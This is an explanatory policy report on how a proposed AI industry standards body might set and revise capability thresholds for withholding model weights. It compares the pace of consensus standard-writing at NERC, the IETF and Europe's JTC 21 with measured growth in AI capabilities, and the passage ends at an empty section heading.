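# How an AI Industry Body Would Set and Revise Capability Thresholds for Withholding Model Weights

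## What would an AI industry body decide, and does one exist yet?

An AI industry body is a private organisation through which the companies that build the most capable AI models write safety rules for themselves. During 2026 a law student, three AI companies and the US Treasury Secretary all backed versions of one, and by the autumn Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to start their own. Such a body could decide how dangerous a model has to be before its developer must not post it for anyone to download. Working out how to write that rule is as hard as deciding what it should be, because committees that work by consensus often need years to agree on a text, and the abilities of AI models change within months.

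### Weights and thresholds

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, many billions of them in the largest systems. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model as a hosted service, where customers send in text and get text back. Others post the weights for download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Withholding weights means not posting them, and a developer that withholds them can still offer the model to millions of customers.

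A company can switch off a hosted model. In mid-2026, after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The government lifted the restriction after informal negotiations, as Mark Thomas (2026) recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare. Thomas thinks this was a bad way to regulate, and he may well be right, but Anthropic was able to restore the model afterward.

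Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Soon after a popular model is released, copies sit on private machines that the developer cannot identify or reach, and taking down the original file deletes none of them. The developer cannot see how people use these copies, cut off someone who misuses one, or repair a flaw discovered later. Anyone with a copy can also train the model a little further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Thomas proposes requiring companies that deploy open-weight models to attest, under penalty, that they have not weakened the safeguards in this way. That might restrain a bank or a hospital, but it would do little to stop a person who has downloaded a copy and does not intend to register with anyone.

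The two possible mistakes therefore have very different consequences. If a developer withholds a harmless model, outside researchers and small companies lose the use of it for a while, but the developer can still post the weights next month. If a developer publishes a dangerous model, it can't be taken back, so the decision has to come before publication. An out-of-date rule can lead to either mistake, because a rule that is too strict blocks useful releases until it is revised, and one that is too lax allows dangerous releases that are permanent.

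A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must act, in this case by withholding the model's weights. One threshold might be that the model gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The trigger evaluation is the test that determines whether a model has reached the threshold.

People sometimes confuse a capability threshold with a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of arithmetic used in training. Thomas would open his proposed body to any entity that maintains a model trained on at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). He says only a handful of models on the market meet this threshold. A developer can count operations without testing for danger, but Thomas concedes that the count measures the scale of training and not what the model can do. A developer with better data or methods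 may produce a model with a dangerous ability using less computation. Thomas wants a capability test to replace the number eventually, but even then his threshold would determine only who joins the body, not what members may publish.

A duty to add safeguards is more like a rule on withholding weights, since it too can begin from a capability threshold. Thomas's earlier essay, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), gives a hypothetical example in which a company's model scores above a set level on a benchmark for biological risk. The company must then submit the results of further safety tests before it deploys the model. If the results are inadequate, it must reduce the risk or hold back the release.

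A company that hosts a model can reduce the risk by filtering requests, checking who its customers are and watching for abuse, because all of this runs on its own servers. Very few of these safeguards still work once the weights are published. There is therefore probably a range of capability in which a company can responsibly host a model behind safeguards but should not publish its weights. A single threshold for both decisions would be too strict for hosting or too lax for publishing, so a rule that only requires safeguards above a certain level does not settle whether the weights should be withheld.

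### Supervised bodies and private ones

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body through which an industry writes, and usually enforces, rules for its members. Proposals for an AI body repeatedly cite a few American precedents.

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 securities brokers, who must belong to it to trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and has the final say over its rules.

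The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards that the companies running the electric grid must follow. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC and can order it to propose a standard on a given matter.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write voluntary standards in the United States if they follow a consensus process with open participation and a right of appeal. ANSI does not write standards itself or police any industry.

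According to Thomas, an SRO is supervised when membership is mandatory, the industry funds it, and a government agency can direct or veto its actions. Its rules then bind members with the force of law, and a member that objects can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court.

A purely private body has only the powers its members give it, and a company that dislikes a rule can leave or decline to join. Rivals who agree to hold back a product may also be violating antitrust law. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83*, a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. An agreement among competitors not to publish certain models looks similar. Congress can write an antitrust exemption into the statute that sets up a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO), as it has done in finance.

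A private body has the advantage that it can start immediately, without an act of Congress. It also has a precedent. Thomas notes that the nuclear power industry created its own unsupervised body after the accident at Three Mile Island. But a federal regulator closely watches the same plants, so we can learn little from this case about how a private body fares alone.

The AI industry already has something like this in the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. The Forum's *Our mission* lists its aims as identifying best practices, supporting the development of standards, advancing safety research and helping companies and governments share information. In April 2026 every major American developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. Thomas calls it a "proto-SRO", which seems fair because it has the membership of a self-regulatory organization but not the powers.

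He objects to leaving things there because a company that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers to competitors. He cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee on the grounds that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". For many safety practices, a voluntary body might still hold if every important company joined, since their commitments would no longer be unilateral. That argument is much weaker for weights, because a single developer outside the body can make a dangerous ability available to everyone.

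### The proposals of April to July

Thomas published the earlier of his two essays on 29 April 2026, while he was a student at Harvard Law School. He wanted Congress to create a supervising agency and require every AI company above a certain size to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO). He considered the Frontier Model Forum the obvious candidate and expected perhaps a dozen members. The SRO would deal only with catastrophic risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that act on their own in dangerous ways. Thomas argued that one advantage was speed, because small changes such as an updated test could take effect at once, while the agency kept the right to suspend them.

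In June Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal governance of AI. Google adopted the FINRA structure and called its version a "FARO". The companies disagreed on some points. Anthropic would identify frontier developers (the companies building the most advanced models) using a combination of financial measures. OpenAI wanted to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes OpenAI's blueprint as a call for a durable national framework with a stronger CAISI. Google also looked ahead to a system in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals.

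A more conventional standards-writing effort began in the same month, with much less notice and before any of the new bodies existed. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academics and civil society to help write a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models, including cyber and biological threats. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits, is running the work.

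Demis Hassabis gave the SRO idea its most prominent backing in July, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). In a personal essay, he called for a US standards body that would test the most powerful systems before their release. The body could be a public-private partnership or an SRO, with federal supervision in either case. Because it would need first-rate technical staff and a lot of computing power, he wrote, its funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

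Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator, modeled on FINRA, that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. In a second essay, published on 30 July, Thomas welcomed the direction but doubted the choice of agency, because the SEC knows a great deal about supervising SROs but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

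The government's involvement then stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order for a body with federal oversight, but the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026). A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), explains further that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government got further involved. Both articles rely on the same reporting from unnamed sources by the news site The Information. It is unclear whether the draft order and Bessent's plan were the same.

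### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google carried on without the government. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that they had been discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed publicly that it was working with the other two on an idea that began with Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the body had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

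According to 李, the plan would have SAFA support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, work out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and certify independent auditors. SAFA would also write the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI already runs some, but people in the industry doubt that it has the money and technical expertise to keep up with increasingly complex models, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) also reports. Some members of the group wanted to add tests to CAISI's. In late September, it was still undecided how the two bodies would divide the work and whether they would duplicate each other's.

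A body that runs the trigger evaluation for a weights threshold can see for itself when the test no longer distinguishes between models, or when a new model does something the test wasn't designed to catch. A body that only writes the standard has to learn this from the companies, their auditors or CAISI, and the companies have an interest in the result.

The plan also leaves out SAFA's enforcement powers, as Stan points out. Brokers have to join FINRA, and the SEC oversees it. Without compulsory membership or a government overseer, SAFA would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum, with a larger budget and perhaps a testing laboratory, than to the FINRA-style body that the press describes and its planners aim for. The industry is not united behind SAFA either. The planners do not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many open-weight developers, although these developers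 could come under later rounds if they build a sufficiently capable model.

As of early December 2026, SAFA appears to be still a plan. One aggregator page in October described it as launched, but no known announcement by SAFA or any of the three companies supports that. OpenAI's statement confirms the joint work, but the name, tasks and date still come only from The Information's unnamed sources. Stan notes that her outlet had not verified the story.

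### The White House Accord

Five days after The Information's story, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and they include the two companies whose chiefs had opposed a new regulator. The Accord is only 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to ...* (2026).

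Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four promises the companies made. Each will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. Each will also have an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor to check them again, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. These promises are not law. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and the text leaves room for turning the steps into legislation later. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law".

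For common standards, the important sentence in the voluntary pact is probably the companies' promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Center for AI Safety thinks this could be the pact's most consequential part if it works as the antitrust waiver that Amodei had said the companies would need before they could coordinate. That is far from certain, because the promise is not an exemption passed by Congress and a court might give it little weight.

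The Accord's deadlines were set on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports them from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls, and each will aim to have had its board committee meet to review compliance. These deadlines are short for standards work, partly because "internal" seems to mean that each company can write its own standards, which may differ from those of the others.

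### No threshold for weights so far

None of this has yet produced a capability threshold above which a developer must withhold model weights. The Accord comes closest with the companies' promise to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, as reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But its four promises set no level at which a company must act on what it finds, and they do not mention weights. Neither do the 3 December milestones, as CNA reports them. SAFA's benchmarks would reportedly determine which models are evaluated, but the reports describe no consequence for publication if a model does badly.

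The proposals from before the summer's stall are no more specific on this point. Thomas reviewed the June frameworks and Hassabis's essay and found rough agreement that a model should have to meet standards before deployment. He found no explanation of who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer contested the finding, and he mentions no threshold for withholding weights in any of them. His own hypothetical case from April can end with a blocked release, but the trigger is a score on a biological-risk benchmark that he never specifies, and the case does not distinguish between hosting a model and publishing its weights.

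His July design does treat open-weight models separately, but it complicates the idea of an industry body setting this threshold because it gives the rules for those models to the government supervisor. The supervisor could keep a registry of open-weight models that have passed testing at public expense, and American companies could deploy only those on the list. The companies deploying them would answer to the supervisor and have no part in the SRO. Thomas does not settle which rules would govern an American member of the SRO that wanted to publish its own weights. SAFA's plan has no supervisor to take on that question, so the body would have to write the rule itself or leave each developer to decide.

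## How are consensus standards written, and where do the years go?

If the Standards Authority for Frontier AI writes a rule on weights, it will probably start from consensus, the method most technical bodies use. ANSI defines consensus as substantial agreement among the parties a standard directly affects. That takes more than a simple majority but not unanimity, so a standard can pass while some participants still object, but the body has to consider every objection and try to resolve it. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010), an economist's study of why such bodies are slow, cites this definition and points out that any interested party can therefore at least delay a standard.

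### What ANSI requires

ANSI requires standards bodies to allow open participation, balance the participants' interests, and provide a right of appeal. No company or group may dominate the process. Standards bodies must also consider written objections and answer them.

These conditions add very different amounts of time. Openness adds a fixed delay, because outsiders need notice of a draft and some weeks to read it. Balance mostly takes effort rather than time, as long as enough people from each part of the industry want to join. The rule against dominance adds delay only where one faction could otherwise have pushed its version through, and the right to appeal adds delay only if somebody uses it. Answering objections probably takes the most time. Nobody knows in advance how many there will be, and a good answer often means rewriting the draft and asking everyone to vote again.

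When FERC, which supervises NERC, set the terms for a grid standards body in 2006, it accepted ANSI's method as one reasonable way to run an open process, but it was "concerned about the time it may take" to write a standard that way. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper on reforming its procedures, reprints this remark. NERC still kept its ANSI accreditation until 2023, and its procedure continues to follow ANSI's model closely. NERC asked ANSI to renew the accreditation in July 2019 and was still waiting for an answer more than three years later, when its staff wrote up their complaints in NERC (2022).

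### From request to enforcement at NERC

NERC is the most useful example because its standards are technical, binding, and written largely by industry experts. The minimum times below come from a January 2023 draft of NERC's *Standard Processes Manual*. NERC adopted similar tiered comment periods that November but kept a final ballot that the draft would have removed.

A project begins with a standard authorization request, a form that describes the problem and the scope of the work. Anyone can submit one. NERC's Standards Committee, which manages the process, can accept the request, reject it, send it back or wait for a better technical justification. NERC posts an accepted request for 30 days of public comment. The drafting team has to address all the comments on a request for a new standard. No one has to reply formally to comments if the request only carries out a regulator's directive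 or if industry experts have already vetted it. NERC can post a revised request again, as many times as the committee allows.

The committee appoints a drafting team of industry experts, often after a public call for nominations. The team writes the requirements, a plan for when they will take effect, and ratings of how serious it would be to violate each one. It can run field tests, but most projects don't include them. NERC's staff then check that the text is clear enough to enforce. The manual sets no minimum or maximum length for this stage. The team and the committee agree on a schedule, and the team can ask for a new one if it falls behind.

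Once the committee approves the draft for posting, a comment period of at least 45 days begins. During the first 30 days, members of the ballot body (the companies and others who have registered to vote on NERC standards) can sign up to vote on the draft. They vote in the last 10 days. To pass, the draft needs responses from at least 75% of those who signed up and two-thirds of the vote, which NERC weights by type of voter. A vote against the draft counts only if the voter explains it in a comment, which gives the drafting team an objection to address.

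The team must answer the comments in writing, though it can group similar ones together. If it decides the draft needs significant changes, it can skip the replies, revise the text and hold another comment period and ballot. The second comment period lasts at least 30 days, and later ones at least 20. There is no limit on the number of ballots, but the committee can stop a project if it becomes obvious that the team will never produce a clear text that enough voters support.

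A draft that passes then goes to a final ballot to confirm the result. This ballot lasted 10 days in the version of the procedure published in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2017). Since November 2023, the drafting team has been able to skip it if the draft received at least 85% approval in the previous ballot. NERC's board of trustees can adopt or reject the standard but cannot edit it. After adoption, NERC files the standard with FERC, which must approve it before it becomes binding in the United States. Companies usually get an implementation period before they have to comply. The drafting team proposes the length of this period, and the voters approve it together with the text of the standard.

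NERC's compulsory periods add up to 75 days if it posts the request once and the first draft wins 85% of the vote. A draft that needs three ballots and then a final ballot spends 135 days in these periods, or about four and a half months. Neither total includes drafting, the board's decision, FERC's review or the implementation period. But if a committee following these rules takes years to agree on a text, the compulsory periods account for little of that time.

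### Two years with one ballot

Real projects take much longer. The table shows the dates that Texas RE, one of the six regional bodies that work with NERC, publishes for BAL-001-TRE-2, a standard on how power plants in most of Texas must respond when the grid's frequency drifts. The team was only revising an existing standard.

| Stage | Dates | Days open |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the request | 17 July to 1 August 2018 | 15 |
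| Nominations for the drafting team | 13 September to 1 October 2018 | 18 |
| Comments on the draft | 6 May to 5 June 2019 | 30 |
| Request for the members' committee to approve the draft | 10 to 24 July 2019 | 14 |
| Ballot | 6 August to 5 September 2019 | 30 |
| Further posting of the text | 17 February to 4 March 2020 | 16 |
| FERC approval | 19 May 2020 | |
| Standard takes effect | 1 July 2020 | |

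The project took almost two years from the first posting to the day the standard took effect. The process was open to comments, nominations or votes on only 123 of the 672 days before FERC approved the standard. The longest gap ran from October 2018 to May 2019, when the team was presumably drafting. Another five months passed between the end of the ballot and the next posting.

Repeated votes can't explain this, because Texas RE lists only one ballot and one round of comments on the draft. It is less clear how the team spent the seven months of drafting. Members may have been arguing, or they may have met every few weeks and written a little each time, as committees of people with full-time jobs tend to do. Texas RE follows its own regional procedure, in which comments on the request stay open for only 15 days, so the case is a rough guide to NERC's continent-wide standards.

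It doesn't seem to have been unusually slow, though. For the next revision of the same standard, Texas RE opened comments on the request in July 2024 and posted a draft for comment and ballot 14 months later, in September 2025. Retiring a different regional standard took almost 11 months from the opening of comments to FERC's approval, even though the text only had to be removed. Some of NERC's national projects take far longer. Project 2020-06, on checking the computer models of power plants, was still open in October 2025, when a Texas RE update listed it as expected to finish "in 2025 or beyond".

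International bodies have also been slow. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, reported in 1991 that its standards took 87 months on average. By 1999 it was advertising that it completed 20% of them in under three years. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) collected these figures and found that most bodies still took several years over a significant standard, despite fast-track procedures. The numbers are old, and standards bodies now do much of their work online, but the Texas dates suggest that electronic voting did not end the delays.

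### How much time disagreement costs

We can't tell from dates alone whether a standard was delayed by slow work or by disagreement. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012, *American Economic Review*) separates the two using records from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the technical standards used to run the internet. The data cover its committees and their proposals from 1993 to 2003, a decade in which the internet went from an academic network to a big business and the IETF became slower at producing standards.

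Simcoe measured how commercial each committee was by the share of its participants who came from the private sector, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. But a commercial committee might be slow for other reasons, such as a harder subject or overworked editors, so he compared two kinds of document that the IETF publishes. Some become official standards, which companies may fight over because an endorsement is worth money. Others put an idea on record without endorsing it. Both kinds go through the same publication process, often in the same committee, so the unendorsed documents give an estimate of how long a document takes when there is little to fight about. Simcoe then tested whether standards slowed down more than unendorsed documents as a committee became more commercial.

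In the 2010 version of the paper, Simcoe estimates that each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the development of a standard. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 percentage points during the 1990s, which implies around eight extra months for a typical standard. The effect grew over time and was larger for the kinds of standard where the underlying technology was changing faster. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others, perhaps because these authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

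Simcoe attributes the slowdown to conflict over who gains. A company will hold out for a standard that suits a product it already has or a patent it owns. He thinks some delay is useful, because the technology improves while a committee waits and the eventual standard may be better for it. In his model, the wait becomes too long only when participants have a private stake in the result and compensating the losers is costly.

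This is good evidence that commercial conflict slows committees down, though I put less weight on the exact figure. The comparison removes only the delays that both kinds of document share. If the standards also became technically harder than the unendorsed documents as companies arrived, that difficulty would account for some of the eight months.

### Delay as a test of quality

Holding out can also do some good. *Choosing the rules for consensus standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2012) models a committee as a war of attrition, a contest in which two sides wait and the first to give up loses. Two companies each propose a standard, and each knows only how good its own proposal is. They can't blend the proposals or pay each other to give way, and neither earns anything until one concedes.

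After that, both benefit in proportion to the quality of the chosen proposal, but the winner gets a larger multiple, W, than the loser, L. Farrell and Simcoe define vested interest as v = (W − L)/L, so v is 1 if winning is worth twice as much as losing. A company with a strong proposal gains more by winning, while its payoff from conceding depends only on its rival's proposal. It is therefore willing to wait longer, and the company with the weaker proposal gives up first. The 2009 version of the paper gives the time at which a company with a proposal of quality q concedes:

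t(q) = (v/r) × [ln μ − ln K(q)]

Here r is the rate at which the companies discount the future, and μ is the average quality of proposals. K(q) is the part of that average from proposals better than q. As q rises, K(q) shrinks and the wait gets longer.

Suppose, for illustration, that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, v is 1, and the companies discount the future by 10% a year. If the weaker proposal has a quality of 0.5, its sponsor holds out for about 2.9 years, and the delay destroys a quarter of the standard's value. If v is 0.1 instead, the same sponsor concedes after three and a half months. But if v is 1 and the weaker proposal has a quality of 0.9, the wait is more than 16 years, even though the other proposal can be better by at most 0.1. Delay is most wasteful when both proposals are good, and Farrell and Simcoe show that picking one at random can then be better than waiting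 for a sponsor to concede.

They also consider letting the companies argue for a while before a neutral party, even one that knows nothing about the proposals, breaks the deadlock. A government agency could do this by setting a deadline and accepting whatever the industry agrees on before then. But a company that already knows its proposal is strong will oppose a random choice, although it might have accepted one before it knew. A standards body should therefore probably adopt its tie-breaking rule before anyone has drafted a proposal.

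An important assumption in Farrell and Simcoe's model, that both companies prefer either standard to none, is reasonable for plugs and file formats but fits a threshold for withholding weights badly. A developer that wants to publish its weights may prefer to have no threshold. Delay does not hurt that developer, so it has little reason ever to concede, and the model probably understates how long it would hold out. A company's willingness to wait also stops being a sign of its proposal's quality. Farrell and Simcoe warn that small companies are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so the contest may favor whichever company can wait longer.

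The three companies planning SAFA keep their strongest models on their own servers, so they might agree on a strict threshold fairly quickly. Adding developers whose business depends on publishing weights would make the body more balanced. It would also make the body slower, if Simcoe is right about commercial conflict.

### Europe's AI standards

The European Union has tried to supplement its AI Act with standards written by consensus. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Regulators presume that a company following one of these standards meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). In *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, who interviewed 23 European organizations developing AI applications,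 call these standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

The work belongs to JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that the two bodies missed a deadline in the fall of 2025 and moved their target to the end of 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were then due to apply from August 2026, so companies might have had to obey the law before they had the standards meant to explain it. Industry groups asked for a postponement.

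Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on the subject, relays three reasons for the delay. First, the standards are complex and broad, while the standards bodies had limited resources and a tight timetable from the start. Second, JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and it has to build agreement among all its members. Third, some of the Act's requirements are new, so the committee could not copy text for them from existing international standards.

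Only the second of these is about reaching agreement. Even a committee whose members agreed on everything would have needed time to work out how to test for something no standard had covered before. But CEN and CENELEC seem to have thought the committee's size was a large part of the problem. In October 2025 their technical boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They also cut the number of stages before publication. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

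The first drafts have since gone out for public comment. Before that, outsiders could follow the work only by getting access to committee meetings or piecing together its progress from minutes and draft work programs, according to a contributor to the AI Standards Hub. CEN and CENELEC aim to publish the key standards in the last quarter of 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after publication the Commission will review each standard against the Act, and that a standard gives companies the presumption of conformity only once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

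JTC 21's standards have to work for many kinds of AI system in many industries, while a rule on weights would concern a handful of developers and a few dangerous abilities. A single threshold would therefore probably take less time to write than the delayed European standards. However, both deal with a new subject, and a smaller committee would still face that difficulty.

### Shorter comment periods barely helped

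NERC has tested whether compulsory waiting causes the delays by shortening the wait and looking at the results. Its staff had concluded in 2022 that many of the inefficiencies of the previous several years came from the request stage, before anyone had drafted a standard. They wanted requests to focus on identifying the reliability problem and leave the choice of solution for later. They also found that people hesitated to use shortcuts the rules already allowed.

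The changes that took effect in late 2023 shortened the repeat comment periods and let popular drafts skip the final ballot. NERC reported that by 2025 its staff could find only modest time savings. Reformers had also proposed that every request already endorsed by NERC's technical committee get the simpler, informal comment period. The industry didn't support making this compulsory, so NERC only clarified that the Standards Committee could choose. Afterward, more of the requests that industry experts had already vetted went through the longer formal procedure than before, the opposite of what the reformers intended.

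The new rules had been in force for less than two years, and a project can easily last longer than that, so the savings may grow. Still, if the compulsory periods take up only a few months of a two-year project, trimming some of them by a couple of weeks can't make much difference. Consensus standards often take years, and in NERC's case most of that time goes to scoping, drafting, revising and waiting for the next step. How much of it is spent on disagreement depends on what the participants have at stake. The eight months that Simcoe found at the IETF is the best estimate here of what commercial conflict can add.

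Disagreement can also prevent a standard altogether. In 2024 NERC's ordinary process twice failed to produce a consensus standard that FERC had ordered, once on keeping solar, wind and battery plants connected during disturbances and once on preparing power plants for cold weather. The board had to complete both under a special power it had held for over a decade but never used. Mitchell reports in *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase* that the board approved a broader overhaul in February 2026. The published accounts of SAFA describe no comparable power to finish a standard when its members cannot agree.

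## How far do AI capabilities move while a standard is being written?

The best AI models change a great deal in the two years it can take to revise a grid standard, while a power plant changes little. Several research groups have quantified the change in AI models.

### The measured rates

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Human completion time indicates how difficult a task is, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

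Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR repeated the analysis with more tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the same doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days but still much shorter than seven months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, uses METR's results at a stricter success rate of 80%. It puts the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.2 months, or 4 months if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is included. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon on its own cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a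 weakness in a target system, doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend too. Its November estimate went out of date in less time than NERC needs to hold three ballots and a final one.

The top score on an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, converts these points into task length. It reports that each doubling of the 80% horizon went with a gain of about five points among the models METR has tested. At that ratio, 14 points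 a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points would mean one every 3.7 months. These doubling times agree well with AISI's estimate but only weakly confirm it, because the conversion comes from METR's own data.

Progress may also be speeding up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much the company's models were accelerating its research. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole industry sped up by 1.9 times, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about two months, but that is a lot to infer from one company. Naam notes that much of Anthropic's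 gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

### What happens to a cut-off

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a drafting period of T months. The table applies this formula to three drafting periods. The shortest is 135 days, the time NERC's required steps take when a draft needs three ballots and a final ballot.

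| Doubling time | Basis | 135 days | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 2.9-fold | 17-fold | 295-fold |
| 4 months | AISI's reading of METR's data | 2.2-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cyber tasks | 1.9-fold | 5.9-fold | 34-fold |
| 7 months | Kwa and colleagues, since 2019 | 1.6-fold | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 2 hours when drafting begins, and the committee decides that developers must withhold the weights of any model that reaches 16 hours. That cut-off is only three doublings away. If the horizon doubles every four months, models reach the cut-off after a year, and the best model has a horizon of 128 hours when a two-year process ends. If it doubles every seven months, they reach the cut-off after 21 months, still before the rule takes effect.

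A cut-off can still be right after models pass it. If models with a 16-hour horizon are dangerous, they will be just as dangerous two years later, and the harm comes from developers being able to publish them before the rule is finished. But if the committee chose 16 hours mainly because it was well beyond what models could do at the time, the rule will cover every new model from the strongest developers, whether or not it is dangerous.

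A forecast of capabilities is a poor basis for a safety limit. The committee could allow for growth by setting the cut-off at 64 times the level of the best current model. But if growth then followed the older seven-month trend, models would take three and a half years to reach the cut-off, and some of those published in the meantime might be dangerous.

Even well-informed forecasts can go wrong quickly. On 14 January 2026, when the record 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best at year's end would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, because a new Anthropic model had been measured at around 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, since its confidence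 interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, her forecast looked out of date in about the time NERC allows for the first round of comments on a draft.

### How long hard tests last

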